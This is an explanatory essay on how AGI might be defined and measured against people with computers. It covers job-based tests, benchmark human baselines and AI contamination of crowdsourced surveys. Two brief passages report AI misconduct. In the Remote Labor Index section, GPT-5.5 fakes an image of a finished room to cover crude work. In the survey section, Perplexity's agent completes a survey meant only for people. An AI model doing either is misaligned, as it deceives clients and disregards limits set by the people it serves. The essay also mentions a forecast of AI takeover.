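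OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI in terms of jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this definition into two requirements. The system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must be able to do that work without a person directing every step. The clerk falls far short of the first requirement but easily meets the second, since she can spend an afternoon on invoices without asking what to do next.

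The charter doesn't list jobs, set a test or pass mark, or specify which humans the system must outperform, so experts can apply its definition to the same model and disagree. Around the start of 2026, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra replied that it did not, because it couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

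### Calls, accounts and patents

Ng's letter doesn't specify the number of jobs, the exact length of the training or the pass mark. A small example shows how much the test's result depends on them.

A call-centre operator, a bookkeeper and a patent drafter all work at computers all day. The patent drafter writes the documents that claim legal rights over inventions. Each can pass a test of her own job. In this example, an outsider needs three weeks of training to match a skilled operator, a year for a bookkeeper and five years for a patent drafter. These times are invented, but their order is realistic. The table shows how many of the three job tests each person would pass.

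| Training for each new job | Operator | Bookkeeper | Patent drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three weeks | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One year | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Five years | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Three days of training is closest to what Ng describes, and with so little training each person passes only the test for the job she already had. If the judge picks one of the three jobs at random, each person has a one-in-three chance of passing.

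If the organisers require two jobs out of three, everyone fails after three days of training. After three weeks, the bookkeeper and the patent drafter pass because they have learned the operator's job, which is the easiest to pick up. The operator may learn as quickly as they do, but she still fails because she has to learn one of the harder jobs. If the organisers require all three jobs, nobody passes with less than a year of training.

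The pass mark matters even when people stick to their own jobs. If the rule were to do at least as well as one experienced operator chosen at random, another typical operator would pass only about half the time. She would pass a quarter of the time if she had to match the best of three operators, and three-quarters of the time if she only had to match the weakest. Even under this last rule, someone typical of the professionals in all three jobs would pass all three tests only about 42% of the time, assuming the results were independent. A competition would need to set the mark within the normal range of professional work, or it would regularly fail professionals.

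The charter's word "most" again raises the choice between counting workers and counting occupations, and adds a third option, counting pay. A hypothetical town has 100 operators earning $40,000 a year, 20 bookkeepers earning $50,000 and 40 patent drafters earning $200,000. A machine that outperforms the operators and bookkeepers can do two of the three occupations and replace 75% of the workers, but those workers earn only 38% of the pay. If pay is the measure, the machine doesn't yet do "most economically valuable work".

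### What several days of work can reveal

A long task tests abilities that a short quiz can miss. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, gives the example of a support specialist at a business software company. She has to learn the common problems, find her way around internal documents, and keep up with new features and faults as the product changes. When she is stuck, she has to decide whom to ask and how to avoid wasting that person's time. The essay also describes a discussion of such jobs in which a group that included people from AI companies and universities broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the biggest barriers for AI.

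*Beyond the Turing Test*, a 2023 essay on the same site, argued that the useful question was whether an AI could hold down a job. Its example was changing a product plan the day after a competitor's announcement. A good answer needs a lot of background that nobody can supply in a short chat. The essay suggested trial projects lasting hours or days, but its author could not see how to design one for jobs that involve a lot of contact with customers or colleagues. Ng's call centre partly solves this, because the test-taker deals with callers as they come.

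A bookkeeping test could work the same way. On the first day, the clerk learns a company's rules for recording expenses. On the second, a supplier sends the same invoice twice under different numbers. On the third, the manager changes the rule for travel costs in a passing remark on Zoom. The clerk does well only if she notices the duplicate, asks about it and remembers the remark. Her spreadsheet will add up whatever she enters, including the duplicate invoice.

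This is also an advantage over MIRI's vocational exams. Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that tests for humans were developed to tell people apart or to judge whether someone is fit for some purpose. A bookkeeping exam doesn't need to check whether candidates can remember on Wednesday what they were told on Tuesday. A machine that can't do this would probably do badly on a test based on the job itself.

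### Other reasons for a good score

A test on a computer leaves out some of the jobs on Nilsson's list, such as washing dishes and repairing engines. This matters little if AGI means mastery of cognitive tasks, as it now usually does. Prior knowledge is a bigger problem. An AI model may have read thousands of patents before the judge's three days of training begin, while the clerk may never have seen one. If the model passes and she fails, the result is very weak evidence about which of them learned more during the test.

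The judge could choose a job with unfamiliar procedures, but this would help only to a limited extent. A reader of *The Batch*, the newsletter that carries Ng's letters, doubted on a forum run by Ng's company that any task designed by humans could be new enough. A judge has to build the task from known kinds of work and software, or nobody could evaluate the results. A new call-centre program will still have menus and forms like those in a model's training data. The model might therefore pass by recombining familiar patterns, without learning on the spot as a person would. The reader still thought a pass would be valuable, and suggested that the test measures "integration fluency", the ability to combine known ideas in new situations under time pressure.

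People recombine familiar patterns too. A skilled operator who starts at a new company already knows how to calm an angry caller and fill in a form. The objection is still a good one, because Ng's rule covers only how well the work is done. The judge could partly address it by also scoring the first day. Suppose the clerk improves from 40 points to 80 and the model from 85 to 86, with a pass mark of 80. Both pass, but only the clerk has shown that she can learn the job. The model may learn just as fast, but it had little to learn in this job.

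Speed and cost can also distort the comparison. If a machine handles ten times as many calls as an operator but annoys slightly more callers, it's unclear under Ng's rule whether it did the job "as well". *Beyond the Turing Test* defines human-level performance at a task as the level at which employers stop paying people to do it. It acknowledges that a cheap, fast machine might displace some workers before reaching that level of ability, though it expects this in only a few kinds of job. Employers have good reason to consider speed and price, but an examiner who wants to measure ability could fix the time allowed and ignore cost.

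The result also depends on which jobs the judge picks and how many. Suppose a machine can do 40% of remote jobs at a professional level. If the judge picks one job at random, the machine has a 40% chance of passing. If he picks ten and requires six passes, its chance drops to about 17%, while a machine that can do 70% of remote jobs has about an 85% chance. Testing ten jobs distinguishes the two machines far better than testing one, but it takes ten times as long.

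One job might be enough to test a person. *Beyond the Turing Test* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says that people are good at judging someone's wider competence from one performance, but that this skill breaks down with AI programs, whose competence can be extraordinarily narrow. An employer who sees the clerk handle calls well can reasonably expect her to cope with emails, but he should check that an unfamiliar AI system can do both. Keeping the job secret helps because a company then can't prepare its system for that job alone.

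After the release of GPT-6 Astra, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Ng's Turing-AGI Test can address this problem if judges set enough different jobs, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published results from it. Benchmarks built from paid remote projects are the closest substitute.

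### Is useful work the wrong target?

Economic value depends on the market as well as on the worker. If free software took over all bookkeeping, a bookkeeper's skill would lose most of its market value, but she would be as intelligent as before. A four-year-old couldn't do any job on Nilsson's list, so she would score zero on a test of useful work, even though she is learning a language and constantly working out how unfamiliar things behave.

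The test could also pass a system that is not generally intelligent. MIRI describes a "Kludge AI", a bundle of narrow programs that are each good at one task, and says it would not be generally intelligent because it might not cope with unfamiliar problems or transfer what it learned in one area to another. With enough programs, it could still pass many job tests. This is partly why unfamiliar games like those in ARC-AGI-3 are appealing as tests. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports François Chollet's view that older benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning.

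Some supporters of economic tests accept that these tests measure something other than intelligence. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000 to turn into $1 million. According to Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money*, he told readers that the aim was to find out whether the machine could have a meaningful impact in the world, not "whether the machine is intelligent as such". The clerk would almost certainly fail, as would most people with a laptop and $100,000, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

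The best reply is that general intelligence may not exist, in which case an economic test can't fail to measure it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares the concept to phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. She thinks general intelligence isn't real either, and that scientists do better to study a range of separate abilities. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a 2025 blog post, largely accepts this as a point about science but argues that AGI still makes sense as a product. It compares AGI to the word processor. "Processing words" is not a single scientific ability, and we still pay people to write, but everyone knows what a word processor is, and it transformed office work. AGI could likewise be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks that people use it instead of hiring someone.

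This is a good defence of testing machines on jobs, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the test measures intelligence. If a machine passes Ng's test in a call centre, an employer learns that it can take calls. He learns about its general ability only to the extent that the job was new to it and other jobs require the same abilities. If the clerk passes, he learns that she is employable, which he could also have learned from a reference.

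The economist Erik Brynjolfsson worries more about the goal than the measurement. Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson's remark that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for. He warns of a "Turing Trap", in which power becomes concentrated and people without it can't improve their situation. He could accept that Ng's test works perfectly and still not want companies to compete to pass it.

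### A milestone without an examiner

Cotra tries to avoid the word "AGI" because she finds it vague, and she thinks people can read phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in very different ways. Her alternative milestone is a self-sufficient AI population. It is reached if, were every human to die suddenly, the remaining AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely.

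The AIs would have to repair power lines, mine quartz for new chips and build chip factories. In the long run they would have to find new materials and energy sources and do new science. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years of early 2026 and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She expects many people who say AGI has already arrived to find that forecast absurd. She counts this in the milestone's favour because it reveals a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides.

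Nilsson required only that machines be able to do the jobs. Cotra's milestone also requires people to have put the machines to work. If humans still maintained the power stations, the AIs might not survive without those people, even if a robot could have learned the job. Cotra defends the added requirement by arguing that AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work once they can.

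Cotra chose the milestone to forecast whether AI systems could take over the world, because AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. It is more informative for that purpose than a week in a call centre, but it is no use as an exam because nobody can run the experiment. Cotra also expects a period when AIs do most of the work and no one is sure how much the few remaining humans matter. The clerk cannot be the standard for this milestone, because no person could keep a civilisation going alone, even with a laptop.

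## How do people with computers score on existing benchmarks?

Ng's Turing-AGI Test has no published results, but several other benchmarks either report how people performed with a laptop and an internet connection or judge machines against work that people did on their own computers. Human scores reported as percentages range from 19% to 92%. Much of that spread comes from who took the test and whether the organisers scored individuals, teams or everyone together.

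### Half an hour per question with the open web

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote so that a search engine would be of little help. Skilled people from outside the field, with unrestricted web access, spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). People who had a doctorate in the subject, or were working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified afterwards.

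Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. If the outsiders knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, then

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.34

and *k* is 12%. The same calculation gives 53% for the specialists. This is a rough model, because a plausible wrong option can attract people who aren't guessing blindly. But it suggests that even with half an hour and a laptop, skilled people found the answer to only about one question in eight. The clerk has less scientific training than they did and would probably score close to chance.

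The specialists' 65% combines the scores of different people, because physicists answered the physics questions and biologists the biology questions. If the three subjects were equally common, a physicist who scored 65% in physics and 34% as an outsider in the other two would score about 44% overall.

AI companies usually report their scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 hard questions. A question qualified only if both of the experts who checked it were right and most of the outsiders were wrong. This rule guarantees that those experts score 100% on the subset and that the outsiders do badly. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so models are now far better at these questions than a person with a search engine.

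### Forty mathematicians in eight teams

In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI invited about 40 people to MIT to attempt 23 problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics. Participants had to show exceptional ability, such as through a PhD or a very strong record in undergraduate competitions. They worked in eight teams of four or five for four and a half hours. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* explains that they could use their laptops to search the internet and write code in any language, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Apart from working in teams, they were in the same position as the clerk when she has an ordinary computer and no AI model.

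The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams generally scored between 13% and 26%, or three to six problems. At least one team solved each of eight problems, or 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model on FrontierMath at the time, solved five, or 22%. That was less than one problem above the team average, and three fewer than the teams solved between them.

Epoch AI gives no scores for individuals, but the eight teams solved an average of 4.4 problems each. That is about 35 correct answers in total, or slightly less than one per participant.

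Epoch AI thinks the average is a little unfair to people and the combined score is a little generous to them. None of the eight teams had experts in all four specialist fields, so every team faced problems outside its members' backgrounds. The combined score gives people up to eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI settled on 20–30% as the human result.

Epoch AI also estimated what people would score on the whole benchmark by reweighting the results to match its full mix of easy and hard problems. This gives 30% for the average team and 52% for all the teams together. But the same method gives about 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the whole benchmark. Epoch AI notes this discrepancy, which is a good reason to give the estimate for people little weight.

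Time may have affected the scores more than the laptops did. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours, or about an hour per problem if they split up the work. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better in a longer contest.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, the hardest level. The contest used only problems from the three easier tiers, so its scores can't be compared directly with Astra's, but Astra seems very unlikely to lose to any of the teams.

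### Tests that most people can pass

GPQA and FrontierMath are hard for people because the questions are specialised. GAIA, which Grégoire Mialon, Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 2023, was designed around tasks meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Its 466 questions take several steps of ordinary research, such as finding a fact on a web page and combining it with a number from an attached file. The people who checked the questions answered 92% correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly.

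The 2024 benchmark OSWorld uses practical tasks instead of questions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes 369 tasks that a person or a model carries out on a real desktop, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. The typical task takes a person about two minutes. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed 72% of them, compared with 12% for the best model at the time.

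These gaps did not last. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. Its 11-point lead over the students is approximate, because the corrections changed some tasks. The students were also unfamiliar with the software, and someone who used the same programs every day would probably have beaten them too.

### An expense claim with 27 boxes to tick

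XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a much longer test. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, which resembles the clerk's work, the test-taker has to follow a PDF guide to file an expense claim in an old-fashioned web portal. The receipts are in an email account, the charges are in a bank account, and the employee's details are in an earlier report. During the work, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. One piece of evidence doesn't match, and the test-taker is supposed to ask the user about it. A language model plays the user and answers questions.

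The benchmark's authors score each task in two ways. They divide it into checkpoints, about 27 on average, and give each task a score *sᵢ* between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes the two totals for *N* tasks as

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Suppose the clerk's claim has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and she gets 26 right but enters the wrong account code. Partial scoring gives her 96% for the task, and binary scoring gives her 0%. If she got each checkpoint right 95% of the time, independently of the others, her partial score would average 95%, but she would complete only 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, of such tasks. At 99% per checkpoint, she would still fail nearly a quarter of the tasks.

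The two scores therefore measure different things. Opus 4.8, the best model in XLANG Lab's own tests, got 54.8% under partial scoring and 20.6% under binary scoring for the same work. The binary score is comparable to its 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, because that earlier test was also pass-or-fail. The drop on the longer tasks is then about 63 points, rather than the 29 or so that the partial score would give. The choice of score can also change the ranking. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

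Later papers give more reasons for caution. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from August, reports scores of 21.2% binary and 53.3% partial for its developers' largest model. That binary score is the highest here, but it beats Opus 4.8's by less than one task. *RSIAgent* used only the 82 tasks that work offline. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used all 108, but a Qwen model played the user, whereas XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of these results predate Astra, which OpenAI describes as leading in computer use.

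The benchmark provides times for people and a check that the tasks are possible. Two annotators completed each task independently, and the team removed any task that remained ambiguous or unworkable. So people can collectively do all 108 tasks, as they can all the games in ARC-AGI-3. One person working at the median pace would need about 170 hours, or more than four working weeks, to do them all. She would also need to know how to use software for engineering drawings, sheet music and video editing. The annotators who wrote most of the tasks prepared by watching tutorials and trying out the programs.

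Tasks that people find easy were often hard for the models. Among tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the models, and 44% were hard. In one task, a promotional window drifts around a booking page. A person can watch the screen continuously and needs no particular skill to click the window's close button, but a model works from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks.

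### Freelancers' work as the standard

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closer to the jobs in Ng's proposal, because people did the work for pay. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 freelancers, mostly to buy samples of past work, and ended up with 240 projects, including animations, building plans, data analysis and jewellery design. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the hiring site Upwork. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

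An AI agent gets the same written brief and input files the freelancer had. Human judges then compare the two pieces of work and decide whether the agent's satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or six of 240 projects.

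By mid-2026 the best result was 15.8%, or 38 projects, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder reported a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%.)

A lack of tools is unlikely to explain the agents' low scores. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a powerful graphics processor if the project needed one. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which could therefore spend almost as much on a median project as the freelancer charged.

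Human judges were also necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, two to three times their scores from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and used an image generator to fake the picture of the finished room. Its 3D model was crude and untextured, but a judge would notice only by opening the file.

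On the RLI, the freelancers' own work passes automatically because it is the reference. A second freelancer of equal skill would score well below 100%, just as a typical call-centre operator often fails to match another one. The gap between Fable 5's 15.8% and 100% is therefore not a measure of how far Fable 5 is from a professional.

The clerk would probably do worse than Fable 5 on the RLI. She could handle some data entry or a simple presentation, but she can't animate an advertisement or model a ring, and she couldn't learn to in a day, even with a laptop and the right programs. Mazeika and colleagues (who include Hendrycks) contrast the RLI with the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, which represents a well-educated individual, and describe the remote economy as an aggregate of many people's specialisations.

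### OpenAI's comparison with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval uses shorter and tidier tasks. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, according to Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*. Experienced professionals compare work by a person in the occupation with work by a model and choose the better one. In an example from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, investment bankers compare surveys of competitors in the parcel delivery industry.

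CoinGeek reported that when OpenAI announced GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or drew 47% of its comparisons with professionals' work, and GPT-5 won or drew 38.8%. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. If two equally good professionals were compared and a tenth of the comparisons were draws, each would win or draw 55%. On that assumption, GPT-5.2 did better than the professionals it was compared with.

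GPT-5.2 did much better on GDPval than later models did on the RLI, partly because the two tests cover different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues say that GDPval tests tasks shared by many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration, at which models were already strong. Another reason is how much the model has to find out for itself. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that each GDPval prompt contains every necessary detail. In GDPx, the firm's own test from November 2026, a model may have to search 2,000 files for the facts about a company sale, and the best model completed only 12% of the work. Bookkeepers and lawyers spend much of the day gathering facts this way.

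The scores are also less certain than they appear because graders sometimes disagree. On a sample of tasks, human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Agreement was above 94% on the RLI, where a judge mainly has to decide whether a client would accept the work.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that a machine could take over a whole profession. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses GDPval's public tasks but rates models on an Elo scale, as in chess, from blind comparisons of pairs of answers. This rating is not a percentage of wins against professionals, and a higher rating doesn't by itself show that a model has overtaken them.

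### Tasks measured in hours

The research group METR uses people as a ruler. It measures how long skilled people take over a task, and then looks for the length at which a model starts to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which works roughly like this:

1. METR pays people to attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
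2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

If three programmers finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. The mean excludes a fourth who gives up after six hours, so the human figure, like the action counts in ARC-AGI-3, covers only people who succeeded. On a task that most people fail, it may reflect the speed of a few very good programmers more than that of the profession.

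The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls. With a horizon of two hours and *b* equal to 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. So its horizon at 80% reliability is only 30 minutes, and a headline that gives one figure without the other can mislead.

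On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour task half the time. Models are also usually several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours.

The people were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, so this is one of the better-matched comparisons between people and models. But the people were new to each project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and says that its times probably overestimate how long someone familiar with the work would need. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people was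 very small and biased and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. The first objection matters more here, since a different group of programmers could make all the times longer or shorter.

The long tasks are the weakest part of the scale. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still not many. Where METR lacks reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. Changing the tasks also raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

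METR needs both tasks that a model fails and tasks that it solves to estimate the model's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could show its limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

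*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published that November, includes much longer tasks. The human times for these tasks are estimates, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). News reports put Astra's time horizon at about a working week. One of them, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relies on The Information. The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

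*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique by Naam that appeared on the same day as the report, argues that such horizons are far too long for real work. Naam looked at figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He found that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. His estimate from the benchmarks is more than 30 times as long. He acknowledges that some of the gap comes from the choice of human, because a specialist can be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. A task that takes a newcomer two and a half hours might take the specialist 15 minutes. The rest of the gap is harder to explain, though Naam's benchmark figure is itself an extrapolation.

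The method also seems to suit software better than other work. The Center for AI Safety tried it on the RLI and found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours.

### Which tests would one person pass?

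The table gives the main results. Where a test uses people's work or time as its standard, there is no human percentage to report.

| Test | People | Conditions | Human result | Model result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Skilled outsiders; specialists | Outsiders had the open web and spent over 30 minutes a question | 34%; 65% | Gemini 3 Pro, 91.9% on the Diamond subset (November 2025) |
| FrontierMath contest | About 40 strong mathematicians in eight teams | Laptops and internet, no AI, 4.5 hours | Average team 19%; all teams together 35% | o4-mini, 22% (2025) |
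| GAIA | People who checked the questions | Open web | 92% | GPT-4 with plugins, 15% (2023) |
| OSWorld | Computer science students | Desktop computer, about two minutes a task | 72% | Opus 4.8, 83.5% on the corrected version (June 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Trained annotators | Desktop computer, median 1.6 hours a task | Two people completed each task | Binary: Qwen-CUA-Max, 21.2% (August 2026). Partial: Opus 4.8, 54.8% (June 2026) |
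| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers in their own trades | Paid projects, median 11.5 hours | Their work is the standard | Fable 5, 15.8% (mid-2026) |
| GDPval | Professionals in their own occupations | Typical tasks from the job | Their work is the standard | GPT-5.2 won or drew 70.9% (December 2025) |
| METR time horizon | Skilled technical professionals | Generally the same tools and instructions as the AI | Their times are the scale | Astra, about a working week (November 2026, from news reports) |

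None of these tests has an official pass mark for a person, so the fairest meaning of "pass" is scoring about as well as the people in the table. By that standard, a typical person with a computer passes GAIA and probably the original OSWorld, because both mostly require patience, a browser and everyday familiarity with software. She could also do some of the office work in OSWorld 2.0 and GDPval, including the expense claim if she was careful.

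Specialists pass in their own fields. A chemist can score 65% on GPQA's chemistry questions, an accountant can do GDPval's accounting tasks, an animator can complete the RLI's animations, and an experienced programmer can do many of METR's tasks. Most of this work requires a laptop, but a laptop is little help to someone without the training. Non-specialists who took GPQA with full web access scored nine percentage points above chance.

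No single person is likely to pass all of GPQA at the specialists' level, all 44 occupations in GDPval or the full range of projects in the RLI. The RLI's projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, or about three years of full-time employment, for people who already know their trades. The FrontierMath contest is harder still if a pass means solving everything, since about 40 exceptional people with laptops left 15 of the 23 problems unsolved.

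## Can a fair baseline be collected when the computer contains AI?

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reasonably propose that people and AI systems do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and external tools. The people should be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (finishing high school, in the United States), so both the clerk and a professor would qualify.

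The rule is easy to apply to a calculator. It is much harder to apply to a laptop whose browser can answer the questions.

### Ten faculties and a percentile

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testing each faculty requires several kinds of task. The organisers keep the tasks private, and an independent party checks them.

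A system's result on a faculty is the percentage of the human sample that it outperforms. If 200 adults take the memory tasks and the system beats 130 of them, it is at the 65th percentile. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, but with ten people it would be about 30, so the system could be anywhere from well below average to near the top. Even 200 people are too few for the highest ratings, because the 99th percentile then depends on the best two or three.

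According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people it beats at memory may differ from those it beats at reasoning.

They would test an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest of the system. They admit that, awkwardly, this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when she gets a calculator or a computer.

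Giving the clerk and the AI system the same tools makes the comparison fair but doesn't make the test valid. Burnell and colleagues point out that a history test no longer measures memory when web search is allowed, and say that testers need to decide which tools to allow for each test. They also note that some systems can call on other AI systems. Under the equal-tools rule, the clerk should be able to call on them too, so the human baseline would come from someone with access to an AI model.

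### What a reader needs to know about the people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, includes a checklist for human baselines. A developer should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. The report should also list any differences between the human test and the AI test. If the developer summarises the human results with something other than the mean or the measure it used for the model, it should explain why. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

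ARC Prize's baseline for ARC-AGI-3 would do fairly well on this list. It would need the explanation about summary measures, because the median player among those who finished a level is very different from the average player.

Many developers do worse. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from the spring of 2025 with the standard. All three contained several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found similar gaps in three years of research papers on machine-written text, even though its reviewers gave credit for any mention of a detail. The people in those papers judged text rather than taking tests, but readers need to know who the people were in either case.

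The entry about resources has become the hardest to fill in. "A laptop with internet access" was a reasonable description when Epoch AI could add "no generative AI" and watch eight teams in one place. It is too vague for someone working at home in 2026, when Google and Anthropic both offer agents that can operate the Chrome browser for her.

### Dinner with Alan Turing

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) measured how many people used AI while taking an unsupervised online survey about drones. In the summer of 2025, 250 people took the survey on either Prolific, a site popular with academic researchers, or Amazon Mechanical Turk. The survey asked for opinions and didn't test ability, but test organisers can recruit people from the same sites. The survey page recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied a question and pasted in a long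 answer from elsewhere, anyone who pasted something into every open question, and anyone who admitted to using AI.

8% of people on Prolific were flagged, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Morris and colleagues had used Mechanical Turk in 2023 as their example of general intelligence at level 0, "No AI".

The flags are not proof, because some people write in another program and paste the result, but the answers support them. When the survey asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants chose a scientist, and most wanted a relative, a friend or someone like Taylor Swift.

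Secret AI use could raise or lower a baseline. A good model would raise scores on hard questions. But only 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple reading check, compared with 91% of the others, even though current models passed it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people pasted in answers to the open questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. A multiple-choice test would have no pasted text to help identify them.

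Precautions against AI use help somewhat. When researchers asked people on Prolific to promise not to use AI, the share flagged for using it fell from four in 50 to none, which could be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. A polite request worked better on AI agents that can fill in a whole survey. Anthropic's agent refused all 30 times when told that the survey was for people only. Perplexity's agent finished the survey seven times out of 30, and each time it ticked the box for people who could not promise to avoid AI.

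*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen answers they believed came from a model, and six of those 44 kept such answers in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey itself.

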